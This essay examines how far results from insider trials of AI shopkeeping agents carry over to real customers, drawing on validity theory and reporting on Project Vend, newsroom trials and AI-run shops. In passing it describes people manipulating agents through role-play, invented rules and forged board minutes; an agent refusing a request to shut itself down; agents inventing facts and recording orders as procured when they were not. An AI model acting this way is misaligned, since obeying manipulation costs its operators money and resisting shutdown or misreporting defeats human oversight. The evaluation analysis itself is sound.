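# How far results carry over when an AI agent is tested by its developer's own staff

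## What is an insider trial, and what would make its results carry over?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Companies that build agents usually test them first with their own employees, members of a partner laboratory or invited enthusiasts. An insider is anyone who works for an agent's builders or operators, or has social ties to them, and an insider trial is a test in which the agent deals mostly with insiders. Several of the best-known public demonstrations of agents at work were insider trials. After release, the agent is used with other people. Whether the results still hold for them is a problem of generalisation that psychologists and statisticians have debated since at least the 1940s.

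In spring 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were employees, who sent their requests over the workplace chat service Slack. One of them light-heartedly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others then ordered metal too, and staff who got to chat with the agent immediately tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic conceded that its employees were "not entirely typical customers".

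A year later Andon Labs, the AI safety start-up that had partnered with Anthropic on the office shop, put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, as Landymore reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026). Somebody who steps in there off the street most likely wants a coffee and has no reason to care which model ordered the bread. (Most likely, because an AI-run shop also draws sightseers. Axios, in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), captioned a photograph from a similar boutique "Confusion meets curiosity".)

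The colleague's request tests whether the agent can price an absurd order and hold out against teasing, while the passer-by's tests whether the shop has a drink in stock at a price people will pay. The office trial could show little about the second, because the agent was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free.

### Pilots, hackathons, dogfooding and red teams

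Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the shop's second phase, describes agents as "entities that can make decisions for themselves and act in the real world". This definition is broad enough to include simple devices such as thermostats. An agent differs from a chatbot because it uses tools over many steps, so an odd request on Monday can change what it buys on Tuesday and charges on Friday. An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and software that turns the text into actions. Two agents with the same model and different scaffolds can behave very differently, so a trial always tests the model and scaffold together.

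Companies test agents under several names, which are a better guide to a test's purpose than to who takes part. A pilot is a limited release to a small group of staff, paying customers or both, which helps an organisation decide whether to release more widely. A hackathon gathers volunteers for a day or a few days to build or try something, and people come to have fun, socialise and sometimes compete for a prize. Dogfooding means that a company uses its own product for real work, before or alongside its customers, so an employee who tests an expenses agent this way needs the expenses filed. A red team is a group of people asked to make a system fail or misbehave, and they may be employees, contractors or outsiders.

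Of these, only dogfooding is an insider trial by definition, since a pilot can use outside customers and a red-team exercise can use hired strangers. In practice the forms overlap. The employees who haggled with the office shop agent were its customers, but Anthropic also described them as "having fun" and saw them as red-teaming the set-up.

### Four kinds of people an agent can meet

What people want from an agent predicts its results better than the name of the event does. The entries below are typical tendencies, and individuals will differ.

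| Kind of person | Motive | Stakes | Knowledge of the system | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Wants the agent or its makers to succeed | Low | Often high | Rephrases and tries again after an error |
| Playful | Amusement | Close to nil; a failed trick costs nothing | Often high | High while the novelty lasts |
| Indifferent | Wants a task done | The task itself: money, time, a missed lunch | Usually low | Low; gives up or goes elsewhere |
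| Hostile | Gains from making the agent fail | Possible profit, possible punishment | Grows with effort | As high as the expected gain justifies |

Each kind of user affects the trial's record differently. Friendly users fix the agent's mistakes as they work, so some failures aren't recorded as failures. Playful testers cause a lot of failures, many of which no ordinary customer would trigger. Indifferent users usually don't explain what went wrong. Hostile users will do work that playful testers would find tedious, such as prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes.

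These are roles, and one person can move between them. Anthropic noticed that its staff had begun to tire of pressing the shop agent for discounts, and counted this among the things that helped the shop. This makes the sales figures harder to interpret, because the agent, its prompts and its customers' interest in making trouble were all changing over the same months, and any of these changes could explain a fall in discounts.

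Many of the people in an office trial are friendly and playful. In a public shop or on a customer-service line, the large majority are likely to be indifferent, with a few hostile people who may cause much of the damage. A trial's target population is the people and situations it is meant to support a conclusion about. Software reliability engineers go further and draw up an operational profile, which lists the situations that will arise when a system is in use and how often each occurs.

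### Ecological validity and representative design

People who doubt an office trial tend to say that it lacks ecological validity. The term has had two quite different meanings, and the older one is more exact. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for the relation between a cue and the thing the cue stands for. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain the idea with a judge who must decide on bail. The judge cannot observe whether the defendant will abscond, so must rely on cues such as the defendant's age and community ties and the seriousness of the charge. The ecological validity of a cue is its correlation, over many cases, with whether defendants later abscond. The correlation runs from −1 to +1, and a cue at zero does not help predict the outcome, even if it seems striking.

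A trial result can be treated as a cue in this sense. Suppose somebody tried fifty agents on office staff, released all fifty, and recorded each agent's failure rate in both places. The correlation between the two sets of rates would be the ecological validity of the office trial. With one agent and one office there is no correlation to compute, so confidence in the trial has to rest on an argument that the office resembles the conditions of deployment. Test designers use the term predictive criterion validity for nearly the same quantity as ecological validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a critique of agent benchmarks, describes it as whether a score predicts performance in deployment. The paper separates this from content validity, which concerns whether a test covers the full range of what it claims to measure, and an office trial can fall short on either.

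Brunswik called his method of making results generalise representative design. He thought psychologists applied a double standard, because they chose their sample of people carefully but generalised freely across situations they had never sampled. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) gives the underlying rule that observations support conclusions only about the kinds of circumstances and objects the researcher has sampled. His favourite example is studies of how accurately people judge character. Such a study might recruit several hundred judges but show them all the same person, which is a sample of one for any claim about judging people in general.

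Brunswik's own demonstration, from 1944, reversed the usual proportions by studying one participant in 180 situations. As Dhami and colleagues recount it, an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine over four weeks. At random intervals the experimenter stopped her, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. This justified generalising across the things she normally looked at, but hardly across people.

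When this scheme is applied to a trial of an AI agent, the agent is the subject, and the people it deals with are part of the environment, as the objects on the student's desk were for Brunswik. For a claim about the agent, three hundred employees are therefore a sample of situations from a single building rather than a large sample of subjects.

Brunswik proposed three better ways to choose the situations for a study. He preferred to draw them at random from a defined population. Failing that, a researcher could canvass, using quota, stratified or convenience samples, though he considered this a primitive kind of coverage. In theory, a researcher could also cover every situation. An insider trial is canvassing of the most convenient kind. Random sampling would require a population to draw from, and the situations that an unreleased agent will face are still in the future. Brunswik had a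 similar problem, and conceded that his 1944 study had no precisely defined population of objects.

Experimental psychologists mostly rejected the method, and Hammond reports two objections. The first is that sampling situations is difficult or impossible. Hammond answered that recordings and simulations would make it easier. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of his in which 21 highway engineers judged the safety of 40 highways from film strips, bar graphs or formulas, using feature values and correlations taken largely from highway records. A developer could similarly test an agent on simulated customers who match known facts about real ones, though Caban counts the gap between simulated and real users as a source of error in its own right. The second objection is harder to answer, because many experimenters say they don't want to generalise and only want to know what happens under the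 conditions they set up. Hammond thought the two sides had reached an impasse on this point. The same defence works for a developer that reports only what its agent did in its own office with its own staff, but it fails once somebody cites the trial as evidence about customers.

### The trouble with "real-world"

According to Hammond, researchers began around the 1970s to use "ecological validity" more loosely, to mean the degree to which an experiment resembles life outside the laboratory. People now praise an office shop as a real-world test in this sense. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, object that researchers who use the term this way seldom define it, and that the scales they use, from artificial to natural and from simple to complex, have no agreed units. Their best example is from more than a century ago, when Edward Thorndike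 studied learning by shutting hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. Wesley Mills protested that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had merely called the boxes unnatural, without identifying anything concretely unsuitable about them.

Holleman and colleagues want researchers to stop using the term "real-world" and name the specific context they study. A study of where people look while they bake a cake together is evidence about that activity, and researchers would need to test whether its results also hold in waiting rooms. They also cite the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who defined a study as ecologically valid to the extent that the environment its subjects experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. This definition suits agents fairly well. By that standard, a laboratory can be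 the right place to observe how children react to a strange room, because the laboratory is strange to them.

Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, defends both the older and newer senses of the term, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. This is compatible with Holleman and colleagues' demand, since one has to know which cues matter before checking whether the experiment preserved them. It also makes the modern sense usable, with ecological validity defined as how well the people, tasks and conditions of a test represent those that the result is meant to describe.

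### External validity on four dimensions

Ecological validity concerns the make-up of the test, while external validity is whether the finding still holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. A finding can hold more widely even when the test was unrepresentative. Some survey experiments on convenience samples, for example, have given much the same answers as experiments on nationally representative samples, because the effect varied little from person to person. Using unrepresentative testers limits how far a result carries over only if the result depends on the ways those testers differ from the people it is meant to apply to.

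Statisticians write the four dimensions as symbols. A trial measures an outcome *Y* under a treatment *T* in a context *c*, averaged over the people *P* who took part. The decision depends on *Y\** under *T\** in *c\**, averaged over *P\**, where the asterisks mark the counterparts after release. For a causal claim, such as that a new tool reduces losses, each quantity is the difference in average outcome with and without the tool. A claim that the tool helps at all needs weaker assumptions to carry over than a claim about how much it helps.

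An insider trial can differ from release in both people and context, and reweighting the results corrects only for the mix of people. In an invented example, 80 of every 100 dealings in an office trial are with playful colleagues, and the agent fails in 20% of those. The other 20 are with colleagues who just want lunch, and it fails in 5% of those, so the overall failure rate is 17%. If only 5 in 100 dealings after release are with playful people and the rest are with people who just want lunch, the same two rates give a little under 6%. This reweighting works if the trial included every relevant kind of person, only in the wrong proportions, and if a colleague who wants lunch treats the agent as a stranger who wants lunch would. It cannot account for kinds of people who never appeared. If everyone in the trial worked for the developer, no weighting of the data can show what changes when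 nobody does.

The office shop differed from a public one on all four dimensions.

The customers in Anthropic's office shop trial were employees of an AI company who had free drinks within reach. The treatment was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in one particular scaffold, with Andon Labs staff restocking the shelves. By the second phase, Anthropic had changed both the model and the tools, so even the next office trial tested a different agent. The outcome Anthropic tracked was the shop's net value over time. The owner of a public shop would also want to know about disputed payments, complaints to the authorities and customers who walked out.

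The context was the most heavily staged part of the trial. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this apparent to the agent. Customers shared a chat channel, so one person's joke could spread to the rest. The agent also encountered a discrepancy in its set-up, because it was communicating through Slack and not by email as its instructions had stated. This is a defect by Bronfenbrenner's definition, because the agent's environment did not quite match what the investigators had described to it. Such discrepancies can also contribute to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change the behaviour under study.

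The money and the goods, however, were real. This improves the outcome measure, because a bad price led to an actual loss, but it doesn't make the participants more representative of outside customers. An engineer's purchase of a can of Coke Zero for $3.00, with a free one within reach, is very weak evidence of what strangers will pay.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists convenience samples, and deployment conditions that differ radically from study conditions, among the threats to external validity. Under its guidelines, every study should specify the population, task, organisational context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold, and what further evidence a wider claim would need. The guidelines address experiments that randomly assign some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others. The office shop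 randomised nobody, but the same requirement suits it. Its findings would apply to something like Claude Sonnet 3.7 with a given set of tools, selling snacks and special orders to its developer's own employees over office chat in spring 2025. A claim about a kiosk in a railway station would need, at least, evidence from sales to commuters.

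## What happened when an AI shopkeeper met colleagues, then journalists, then the public?

Between spring 2025 and the end of 2026, Andon Labs ran versions of its shopkeeping agent for Anthropic's staff, then for journalists at two publications, and finally for walk-in customers from the public. The job stayed roughly the same while the customers changed, so the series comes closer than any single trial to showing how the choice of testers affects results. However, the agents also kept changing, which complicates every comparison.

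### Phase one: Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic called the office shop Project Vend and nicknamed the agent Claudius. The first phase lasted about a month. The shop was a small fridge with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent's instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. It chose the stock, set prices, reordered goods and answered customers.

Anthropic reported some successes. The agent quickly found two suppliers when somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, and it took up an employee's idea to sell special items on pre-order. It also refused orders for sensitive goods and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic remarked that the customers were untypical while praising these refusals, but the remark is at least as relevant to the losses.

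Employees persuaded the agent over Slack to issue discount codes, and many others then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop's net value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below cost.

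These losses depended on the customers to different degrees. Discounts required customers to ask, usually more than once. The losses on the cubes required customers with an odd sense of fun, but the underlying error, quoting prices without looking up costs, would lose money on any unfamiliar product. Other mistakes required no mischief from customers and would hurt a shop in a railway station too. When one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told people to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. It raised a price in response to high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a type of citrus fruit.

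The oddest episode also seems to have started without prompting from customers, though Anthropic does not know what triggered it. On 31 March 2025 the agent invented a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

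### Phase two: newer models, a CEO agent and a profit

For the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a web browser for checking prices, a system for keeping customer records and a way to collect payment before it placed an order. It could now always see what it had paid for each item. New prompts made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request. Anthropic counted this change among the most effective, although customers then paid more and waited longer.

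Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as CEO and put some pressure on the shopkeeper. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But the CEO agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, each of which gave up the whole revenue from a sale. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of the CEO agent.

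A third agent designed T-shirts, hats and other branded goods, many of which sold at a decent profit. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative margin became rare as the phase went on.

Anthropic found that Claudius had become reliable at finding goods, setting a price that left a margin, and completing the sale when customers acted in good faith, but that adversarial employees could still exploit its eagerness to please. One product engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. When someone else reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and dropped the idea after a colleague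 told it that it had no authority to hire. During a vote on the CEO agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence to speak for an entire department. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was now the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take the post back.

Insiders caused the problem in two of the three incidents, the onion contract and the chief-executive story, and insiders resolved it in all three. The onion contract never became a legal problem because someone who knew the law was reading the channel and spoke up. Few customers of a public shop would do that. Helpful colleagues therefore probably improved the second-phase results while mischievous ones made them worse, and nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

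### How much of the profit came from bored customers?

Published reports document the testers' fading interest. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* described attempts to fool or jailbreak its agents at AI laboratories and technology companies, usually several a day at every site. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* mentions Andon Labs machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI as well. By December 2025, Anthropic was reporting that attacks by its own staff had slowed after many months and that an AI-run business in the office had come to seem normal. The staff who no longer pressed for deals had largely moved on to other tricks.

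Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, attributed the calm to the machine's performance, telling Fortune that after six months it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The machine may have improved while its customers ran out of jokes, and the two effects can't be told apart from the profit curve alone.

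Discounts show why, because their number is the number of requests multiplied by the share that the agent grants. Discounts would fall by 80% if the agent granted requests at a fifth of its earlier rate, if staff made a fifth as many requests, or if staff made half as many and the agent granted them at 40% of its earlier rate. Anthropic published the fall in discounts without the number of requests. The CEO agent turned down roughly one in nine of the requests for leniency that reached it. Unless most of those refusals were of discounts, much of the drop must have come from better prompts or from people asking less.

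The evidence that the agent improved at ordinary trade is stronger. Staff boredom wouldn't explain why it looked up the cost of a tungsten cube. The staff in New York and London also started dealing with the agent later, although they had surely heard the stories, and the weekly figures for all locations combined still stayed mostly positive. Equipment helped too, since the cubes became much easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. Better pricing probably explains a good part of the margin on honest sales. The fall in discounts can't be credited to the agent without a count of how often people asked for them.

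A cleaner check would test the old and new set-ups on people who were not yet bored. Anthropic did something close to this when it took both set-ups to a newspaper.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic asked The Wall Street Journal to be the first outside organisation to try the agent. Joanna Stern, who wrote about the trial in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), agreed because it sounded fun. The machine was a cabinet with a touch-screen till and a fridge bolted to its side. It had no locks or sensors, so payment relied on honesty and a security camera Stern had fixed to the top. The agent started with $1,000, and the trial lasted three weeks.

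The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from the first office shop. While only a handful of journalists were in the Slack channel, the agent followed its rules strictly. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 at all, and it refused to order cigarettes because selling them requires a licence. Then the newspaper opened the channel to nearly 70 people. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent hours and sent more than 140 messages persuading the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually announced a two-hour event at which everything would be free. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told the agent that an invented company rule required it to stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero.

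Around the same time, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then, only about a week into the trial, it was more than $1,000 in the red. (The headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the journalists returned the PlayStation.) In this version a human, Stern, had to approve every purchase. A manager guarding a real budget would presumably have stopped the order for a games console, but Stern was taking part in the experiment and wanted to see what would happen.

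After a week Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to the second version, which had Sonnet 4.5, the CEO agent and permission to place orders of up to $80 without approval. The CEO agent ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius again rejected price cuts and strange requests. Long then returned with a PDF describing the business as a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees, and with forged minutes in which the board suspended the CEO agent's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius warned the CEO agent that the minutes looked fabricated. The CEO agent at first demanded confirmation from one of four named people, but after discussing it further with Claudius, it accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

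The companies said the agent may have lost track of its goals and rules because its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, had filled up. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team behind the project, added that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the version ordinary Claude users get. This difference in safeguards limits what the trial can show about Anthropic's commercial products, whoever the testers are.

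Anthropic called the newsroom an adversarial environment that it did not control. The journalists were outsiders, but they had a good deal in common with the staff in San Francisco. They had accepted an invitation to test the machine, they enjoyed haggling with it, and they faced no consequences for deceiving it. In a real business, an employee who forged board minutes to get a games console would risk dismissal and perhaps prosecution. The journalists also had a story to write, which would have been duller if the agent had sold crisps without incident. They were more skilled than an ordinary group of playful testers. Few shoppers know how a boardroom coup works, and Graham called the journalists the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen.

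### Twenty-five people at Fortune

About six months later, ahead of a conference in Arizona, Andon Labs gave around 25 editors and reporters at Fortune an agent called Vendo, which was meant to buy essential items for attendees. According to Lichtenberg, the staff immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy edible insects, firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to fake a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told the agent to treat the request as official, but Vendo rejected that too. Less reassuringly, it also refused a request to shut itself down and hand control back to a human.

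The rejection of the forged letter at Fortune may show progress after the newsroom coup. But The Wall Street Journal's first agent also began with firm refusals, and within days it bought a games console it had ruled out. The single failed forgery at Fortune is therefore better compared with the first days of the newspaper's trial than with its third week. Fortune's agent also had a different task and about a third as many users, and Lichtenberg's account does not name the model behind it.

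The more useful finding was that Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once. It recorded items as procured when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time. Petersson conceded that an agent that is very good at a single task gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. The staff's joke requests added to the load, but the failure didn't depend on anyone deceiving the agent, so a busy office of sincere people could cause it too.

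### A shop and a café open to the street

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. According to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna a budget of $100,000, and the store lost around $13,000 in its first weeks. Two human employees greeted customers and stocked the shelves. Customers made purchases by picking up a corded telephone and telling Luna what they were buying.

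PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* (2026) describes a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount and got a free sweatshirt. An NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle and failed. These attempts look very much like the ones in the office, but the shop's main problem was that hardly anybody bought anything.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGATE reporter who wrote that by September the balance was down to $60,000 and revenue was far below token costs, the fees for the text that the model reads and writes. The reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon despite its good location. When the reporter asked the agent for an Olipop, a brand of soda in the shop's own fridge, it replied that it didn't sell lollipops. Slashdot also quotes *IEEE Spectrum*, whose interviewer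 spoke to a clerk about an hour into a shift. Two customers had come in by then, and both left with free pins and stickers without buying anything. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published on 2 December, shows that Luna now runs on Claude Fable 5.2. The screen in the photograph also displays an unlabelled figure of $26,247.21.

More figures are available for the Stockholm café. It opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at first it drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported revenue of more than $4,000 in the first fourteen days. One man paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to hand out, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry renamed after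 it. If the revenue includes both deals, they made up roughly 30% of it. The start-up, at least, was probably paying for attention that an ordinary café could not have offered.

By the middle of May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, although part of that went on setting up, Landymore reported. The agent had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it forgot the bread. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed its limited context window, because the agent could not remember old orders once they dropped out of the window. After about two months Andon Labs replaced Gemini with a GPT model from OpenAI. Andon Labs said in a post that Gemini had spent $15,000 with suppliers while taking in just $9,000, and that it had been easy to fool. The post was shown in a 2026 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026).

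The change of model brought only a modest improvement, and the café still wasn't making a profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days and token costs that equalled or exceeded the takings on many days. Even if only half of the early visitors bought anything, purchases had fallen by more than half. The most likely reason is that most people who wanted to see an AI-run café had now seen one, though the weather, the menu or the change of model may also have contributed.

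Andon Labs' San Francisco agent had posted a similar worry thirteen days after its shop opened. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in the agent's name, said that some customers came out of curiosity about AI and predicted that novelty would bring people in only once. Axios found that some of that month's visitors had made a special trip after hearing of the experiment, while others learned about it as they walked past. A shop's opening weeks are therefore a poor guide to its later trade, much as the first weeks of an office trial are to how often staff will try to trick the agent.

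The agent in the office shop also mostly didn't have to guess what people wanted, because Anthropic's employees requested specific items over Slack and then bought them. Nobody on a San Francisco street does that, so Luna had to choose stock for customers it knew nothing about, and it filled the shelves with board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers. The second phase of Project Vend is decent evidence that an agent can find requested goods and price them sensibly. It could provide little evidence about how well an agent chooses stock without requests, which was the skill Luna most needed in the public shop.

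The public trials also involved suppliers and officials who had not agreed to test anything. In the first office trial, Andon Labs had played the wholesaler itself. The Stockholm agent dealt with real wholesalers, and when it made a mistake it often sent them several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a drawing of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the drawing back. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected that experiments like this take time from people who never opted in, and argued that a human should review any outgoing action that affects others. His objection is ethical, but the people it concerns were also those in the whole series whose reactions were least influenced by the experiment, since they mostly just wanted a correct order or a usable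 drawing.

### Separating the customers from the agent

| Trial | Model | Set-up | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic office, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | One agent with basic tools | Anthropic staff | Overall loss |
| Anthropic offices, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | CEO agent, cost records, fixed procedures | Staff in three cities, some of them tired of haggling | Mostly profitable weeks |
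| The Wall Street Journal, first week | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Human approval of purchases | A handful of journalists, then nearly 70 | More than $1,000 in the red |
| The Wall Street Journal, remaining weeks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CEO agent, orders of up to $80 without approval | The same newsroom | Everything free again |
| Fortune, 2026 | Not named | Procurement for a conference | About 25 journalists | Rejected a forged letter, lost track of orders |
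| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first, Claude Fable 5.2 by December | Human shop staff, purchases by telephone | Sightseers and passers-by | Down from $100,000 to $60,000 by September |
| Stockholm café, from April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then a GPT model | Human baristas | Sightseers at first, few customers by November | No profit |

Most neighbouring rows differ in several columns, so comparing them in order explains very little. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) repeats a description of the café as a "controlled experiment", which in the usual sense would require a second café that differed only in having a human manager.

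The most informative comparison is among four of the rows, because the office and the newsroom each used both the older set-up and the newer one. In the offices, the business went from loss to profit after the upgrade. In the newsroom, the agents ended up giving everything away both before and after it. The benefit of a better model and a CEO agent therefore seems to have depended on who was shopping, and a forecast based on the office alone would have been badly wrong for the newsroom. However, there is only one case of each combination, and the office staff had months to lose interest while the journalists had three weeks. The upgrade did seem to make the journalists work harder. An invented rule in a chat message was enough to bring prices to zero the first time, but the second time it took forged corporate documents, which one of the agents correctly identified as suspect.

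The model, the tools and the newsroom stayed the same when the group grew from a handful of journalists to nearly 70. This is the closest the series comes to testing the effect of group size alone, but a larger group also brings more messages, a fuller context window and a wider range of people. The range of people matters a great deal because the shop has one set of prices, so one person who persuades the agent to give goods away makes them free for everyone. As an invented example, suppose that one journalist in 50 is willing to spend an afternoon wearing the agent down. A group of five has about a 10% chance of including such a person, compared with about 76% for a group of 70. The agent could therefore seem much easier to manipulate in the larger group even if it responds to any given argument in the same way.

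The café switched from Gemini to GPT while staying in the same premises. Petersson himself urged caution in comparing the two models. The new model took over as the sightseers were thinning out, and the storeroom may already have held enough napkins and gloves to keep its spending down for months. The people still buying coffee there in November were probably closer to ordinary customers than anyone at Anthropic or in the newsrooms, but they made fewer than ten purchases a day, which leaves fewer than about 300 a month from which to judge the agent.

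## Why do colleagues treat an agent differently from strangers?

The reporter who sent more than 140 messages to a newsroom vending machine could gain at most some free snacks. A customer who cared only about money would have given up long before. People in economics experiments also act against their financial interest when they give cash to strangers they will never meet, and economists have argued for years about whether the same people would do so outside the laboratory. This matters for office trials because an employee who deals with the company's own agent is in much the same position as a laboratory subject. The employee knows that somebody is watching, risks very little, and has a fair idea of what the organisers hope to learn.

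### Money against conscience

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, model a person who weighs money against a moral cost or benefit:

*U*ᵢ(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*ᵢ(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*ᵢ(*a*, *v*)

*U* is the person's utility, or how good the result is by their own standards, and *a* is the action they choose. *W* is the effect on their wealth, which grows with the stakes (*v*). *M* is the moral payoff, which is negative if the action feels wrong. It depends on the harm to other people, which also grows with the stakes, the strength of the social norm or law against the action (*n*), and scrutiny (*s*), or how closely others are watching. The subscript *i* reflects that people have different moral codes.

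If a choice has no moral side, such as one between a stock index and a bond index, the person takes the more profitable option. If the profitable option is frowned upon, the person gives up some money to avoid doing wrong, and gives up more when the norm is stronger or the audience is closer. Higher stakes usually push people towards the profitable option, but not always, because the wrong also becomes more serious, and people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions.

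Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee could trick the office shop's agent out of a $3 drink, but that doing so would take $5 worth of the employee's time. In a public shop, the trick would also mean cheating a shopkeeper, perhaps in front of a queue. If that feels as bad as losing $20, the total is 3 − 5 − 20 = −$22. In the office, the loss falls on an experiment that the employer set up partly to see what would go wrong, so cheating may hardly feel bad at all. If it doesn't feel bad, the total is 3 − 5 = −$2, which still isn't worth the trouble. An employee who plays the trick anyway must be getting at least $2 worth of something else, such as amusement or the approval of colleagues.

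A weak conscience therefore can't explain the pranks in the office shop by itself, and the moral term *M* has to be positive. Levitt and List assume that more scrutiny raises the moral cost of an action, which fits cases where the norm is against it. When colleagues admire a good trick, the norm is in favour of it, so *n* is in effect negative and each extra onlooker increases the reward.

The amount of money at stake can also change how people behave. In one experiment that Levitt and List cite, people dividing a sum with a stranger offered a median of 40% when the sum was $10 and 20% when it was $100. Another experiment found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. If the same holds for agents, it matters little whether an office shop sells $3 drinks or $40 headphones, but a trial with snacks is weak evidence of how people would treat an agent that can approve a $5,000 refund.

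### An audience can encourage mischief or courtesy

Most of the evidence on scrutiny comes from games in which the norm favours generosity. In the dictator game, one person receives a sum, often $10, and decides how much of it to give to somebody else. Under ordinary conditions, 22 of 48 people gave at least $3, but only 12 of 77 did when even the experimenters could not tell who had given what. In a different experiment, 88% of people gave something when the computer screen showed a picture of a pair of eyes, compared with 55% when it did not. Scrutiny had a similar effect on a British fruit farm where one worker's high output reduced the others' pay. Workers took this into account only when their colleagues could see how fast they were working.

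The anonymity result is open to doubt. Levitt and List mention two later studies that challenge it, and a warning from psychology that elaborate secrecy may itself hint that the experimenter expects selfishness. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, adds that the secrecy seems to have made some participants doubt that they were dealing with a real person. With an AI agent that doubt is justified, because although an owner bears the loss, there is no clerk to hurt or embarrass. People may therefore be less considerate to an agent than to a human shop assistant wherever they meet it, so this part of their behaviour in an office trial could well carry over to a public shop.

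An employee who finds a clever way to trick an agent in an AI company's shared chat channel gets a laugh from colleagues, and possibly some professional respect, since finding faults in models is part of many people's jobs there. Strangers are less likely to have this incentive, because someone like a commuter who persuades a kiosk's agent to give away a sandwich has no such audience.

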